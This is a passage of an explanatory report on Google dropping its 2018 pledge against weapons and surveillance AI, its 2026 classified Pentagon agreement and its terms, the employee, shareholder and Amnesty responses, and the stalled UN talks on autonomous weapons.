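Google's political argument was that countries are competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should help protect national security. Hassabis later put this more bluntly, telling Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and Perrigo that nobody could take it for granted that those values would win.

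DeepLearning.AI, the education company of Andrew Ng, made the moral version of this argument. Ng also founded the research team Google Brain. The company's unsigned *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* holds that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that people who live in them have a responsibility to support fellow citizens who risk their safety to protect them. On this view, refusing to help the military can also do harm. An engineer who won't work on a system that warns soldiers of an attack leaves those soldiers less safe, and they have no say in that decision.

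There is some evidence that the technology is worth having. According to the BBC, British MPs argued in January 2025 that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI offers "serious military advantage". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who used to work on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that AI was increasingly important to the American military. He thought it "makes sense" for Google to update its policy to match. But Schwarz called the usefulness of military AI "still very much speculative".

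EFF replied that democratic control of AI is "of little comfort" to people whom faulty AI spies on or kills by mistake. That is true for them, but someone who thinks that democracies will make fewer such mistakes, or that losing a war to a dictatorship would be worse, could still want Google to help. The better objection is that democracies may not behave differently. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a former Google employee, told Tiku and De Vynck that the American state had "routinely" broken the limits of international law and human rights. If so, selling only to democracies is not enough of a safeguard, and the supplier needs conditions of its own. Google did not define a democracy in its announcement or promise to turn other governments away.

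The argument about helping democracies is also hard to reconcile with the argument that AI models are widely available. Google's help gives democracies little advantage if models are a commodity, and if that help matters a great deal, then so did Google's refusal to give it. Hassabis can avoid the contradiction by saying that general models are a commodity and only Google's specialised work is valuable. But then the case for the change depends on specialised work, and the pledge already allowed the examples he gave.

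However, Hassabis told Axios that he did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though some countries were building them. Google's new AI Principles contain no such rule, so this is a personal view that would no longer guide the company if he left.

Some defence specialists had opposed Google's restraint from the beginning. In June 2018 a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, argued that the military would inevitably adopt AI and would need researchers from companies like Google to help it stay "on the right side of ethical lines". It said companies that withdrew were creating "a great moral hazard". Maven partly supports this argument, since the project continued with another supplier after Google left. But a company can influence a customer's ethics only if it knows what the customer is doing and can refuse to take part.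 Google had little such knowledge or power to refuse under Nimbus, and deleting the list removed one of its published grounds for refusing.

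## Have Google and governments done what Amnesty asked?

By December 2026, neither Google nor governments had done what Amnesty asked. Google had not restored the pledge and had agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Governments had spent nearly two more years discussing autonomous weapons without starting to negotiate a treaty. By then, Amnesty was asking for much more than it had in February 2025.

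### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In July 2025, five months after deleting the pledge, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its purpose, as quoted in Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which range from combat to office paperwork.

The 2026 Pentagon agreement went further because it put Google's models on classified networks. The news site The Information reported it on 28 April, and a Google spokesperson called it an extension of an agreement from the previous November. Google has not published the text. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the phrase about lawful purposes came from a single anonymous source.

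The table lists the reported terms alongside legal experts' interpretations, taken from their comments to Nolan and from The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock is a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, and Amos Toh works at New York University's Brennan Center.

| Subject | Reported term | Legal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" | The government can do what it likes within the law (Bullock) |
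| Domestic mass surveillance | The system "is not intended for" this and "should not be used for" it | Such use would be unwelcome, but not a breach of contract (Bullock) |
| Autonomous weapons | The same wording, for weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Oversight need not put a person between finding a target and firing (Toh) |
| Veto | Google gets no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions | Google cannot enforce the two limits above |
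| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | Google must remove a safeguard that blocks a lawful use (Bullock) |

The Next Web says the deal has no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, whereas The Decoder and Nolan report the clause on intended use. If Bullock is right, the difference matters little in practice.

The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. Each purchase may be legal, but the combined data can show in detail where millions of people go and whom they know. Google's agreement would therefore permit what most people would call mass surveillance.

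A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a consensus against "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language about lawful use.

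Refusing was also risky. After Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court. A Google executive in early 2026 had good reason to think that the company would lose far more than one contract if it firmly refused.

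But Google seems to have had some room to negotiate these terms. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February and says it kept full control of its safety systems. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other clauses may weaken the guarantee.

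### Would the 2018 pledge have barred the agreement?

The pledge, read literally, probably would not have stopped Google from signing the agreement, but it might have stopped Google from doing everything the agreement requires. This is an interpretation, and Google has never had to decide the question.

The weapons item depended on a technology's principal purpose. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Pentagon staff may well use it mostly to summarise documents. The item on international law and human rights also depended on purpose, and Google could answer that it had agreed only to lawful purposes, though a critic could reply that American law differs from international law. The surveillance item comes closer to applying, because profiles built from brokers' data might breach internationally accepted norms even where American law allows them. But Google would say that the Pentagon had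 built the profiles, using a tool made for something else.

Google's agreement to adjust its safety filters is harder to defend. Suppose military analysts want to use Gemini to read intercepted messages and rank the senders as possible targets, but a filter blocks the request. If the Pentagon asks Google to adjust the filter, Google has to help under the agreement, provided the use is lawful. Google's engineers would then be altering a system so that it picks out people to attack, which looks very much like directly facilitating injury. The pledge covered a technology's principal "implementation" as well as its principal purpose, so a version altered for targeting would be hard to defend on the grounds that Gemini's principal purpose was still general.

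If the pledge had still been in force, Google's lawyers would have had a reason to strike out the filter clause, or to ask for an exception for targeting, before anyone signed. The pledge might have changed the terms of the deal without preventing it.

### Pressure from employees and shareholders

On 27 April 2026, the day before the news broke, Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google's representatives could not find out how the Pentagon used the technology on a classified network, so only refusing the work could guarantee that the technology wasn't misused.

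The Next Web counted more than 560 signatures on the day of signing, while The Decoder reported more than 600. By 4 May the total had reached about 1,000, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. That is about a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter in 2018, when Google was much smaller.

The same researcher said that many employees did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced it internally. Low turnout therefore does not necessarily mean that most employees approved. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also made people more cautious. Some DeepMind staff in London have since tried to form a union.

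Several people left Google. René Mayrhofer, who also works at Johannes Kepler University Linz, signed a public statement in June, noting that his resignation from Google was pending because of the deal. Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, describes months spent trying to stop the agreement from inside the company. Turner had drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts, and reports that management never evaluated them.

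Turner also accused senior colleagues of breaking a separate promise. In 2018 Hassabis, the senior Google researcher Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself promised not to take part in, or support, the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks anyone who made that promise and stayed should explain themselves, renounce it or resign. The agreement makes the promise much harder to keep, because Google has no veto. But it does not prove on its own that they broke it, since nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether Gemini has contributed to such a weapon. Dean left Google in August, though Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

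In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the April announcement. About a dozen resignations and 4,000 signatures had been enough to end Google's part in Maven, but Google kept the Pentagon contract in 2026.

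Some shareholders also pressed Google's parent company, Alphabet. In Proposal 11, on the ballot at its annual meeting on 5 June 2026, they asked for a report on whether gaps in oversight could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, and gave Project Nimbus as an example. They did not ask Alphabet to restore the pledge or end any contract, although they said the 2025 change to the AI Principles had made them more worried.

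*World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zevin Asset Management led the group behind the proposal. Its members, more than 40 investors in all, held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares (roughly 0.05% of the company). Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a much bigger investor, then announced that it would vote for the proposal. Alphabet opposed it, saying it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for privacy and security. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that follows Jewish values, objected that the proposal singled out Israel.

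The backers did not expect to win. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each and between them control a majority of the votes, so any proposal they both oppose will fail. This also makes the published percentages misleading. If the founders cast 52 of every 100 votes against a proposal and it gets 20 in favour, the result looks like a heavy defeat, yet more than 40% of the other votes supported it. (These figures are only an illustration.)

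### Amnesty's harder position

In February 2025 Amnesty asked Google not to develop or sell systems that could enable serious human rights violations. On 16 June 2026 it published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, which Access Now, a digital rights group, also released. The signatories were 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including Mahmoudi and more than 50 people who gave Google or DeepMind as their employer.

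In the statement, Amnesty asks companies and states to halt the supply of AI for the military "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This would cover target generation software, biometric surveillance and large language models such as Gemini, even if they were built for general use. Amnesty also asks companies to withhold AI for non-lethal military decisions until "meaningful human control", accountability and transparency become possible. It asks states to stop using AI for targeting and to disclose how they use it in war.

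Amnesty and its co-signatories reject "at present" the idea that enough human oversight can make military AI acceptable, an assumption behind Google's agreement and much of the UN debate. They argue that when software produces targets faster than people can examine them, the person in charge becomes a "rubber stamp". They cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

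That rate is alarming, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Many officers can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared some of the list months earlier. The signatories concede that AI's precise role in the strikes remains unclear.

One loosely worded demand is that companies not contract with armed forces that commit "possible violations" of international law, which could describe almost any army at war. Access Now's published version lists the demands to stop selling targeting and decision-support systems under companies, while Amnesty's lists them under states. This is probably a formatting error, since the opening paragraphs address both companies and states.

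A serious objection to a halt is that only the most scrupulous armies would observe it. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Every country might be safer if all held back, but each fears that an enemy will not. Compliance is also difficult to check, and the signatories propose no way to do so. An inspector can count missiles more easily than find out whether an officer used a language model to choose their targets.

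Amnesty could reply that an army must spare civilians even if its enemy does not, so it may not bomb a market because its opponent bombed one. This reply is sound if AI targeting is unlawful in itself, but the signatories say only that such systems "arguably cannot" respect the laws of war. If some uses can comply, a halt would prohibit lawful methods of defence, and perhaps some that protect civilians. For example, software that compared a target list with recent satellite images would count as AI in the kill chain under the statement's wording, but it might have detected the wall around the school in Minab.

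Amnesty also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May about the human rights risks of military use of AI. It had not corresponded with either company about this before. OpenAI replied on 12 May, and Amnesty published the reply as *Global: Response from Open AI to Amnesty International*. Anthropic had not replied when the joint statement came out in June.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Amnesty's second demand was binding law. The main international effort takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already has five protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

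Support for rules on autonomous weapons is broad. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed another resolution in October 2026. But Assembly resolutions are not binding. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

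The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was supposed to take the next step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
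3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties adopted roughly that last version. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. The result may still be a binding protocol, but NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the rules could equally be optional.

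Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the countries that also resisted binding rules.

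Some of these governments argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that those laws hold a commander accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". A government could accept this and still see no need for a treaty, since the commander who deploys the weapon remains responsible. But it is harder to hold commanders responsible when they could not have predicted what the weapon would attack.

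Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that negotiators can finish such a treaty in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on them, but it would not bind the United States, where Google is based.

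Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most of what Mahmoudi warned about in 2025. Target generation software and semi-automated signature strikes can leave the final decision to a person, which would put them outside the treaty, and mass surveillance technology is not a weapon.

Broader talks on military AI have produced nothing binding. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A separate series of summits began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the declaration.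 Just Security reports that Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. Google must follow the Act when it sells Gemini to a European bank or police force, but not when it supplies a version that an army uses only for military purposes.

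The main US rule specific to autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, much as Google rewrote its AI Principles.

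American policy has moved towards faster adoption of military AI. The Canadian think tank CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a 2025 national security strategy in which the government promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 memo from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. These choices matter for Google's agreement because a contract for "any lawful government purpose" restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does.
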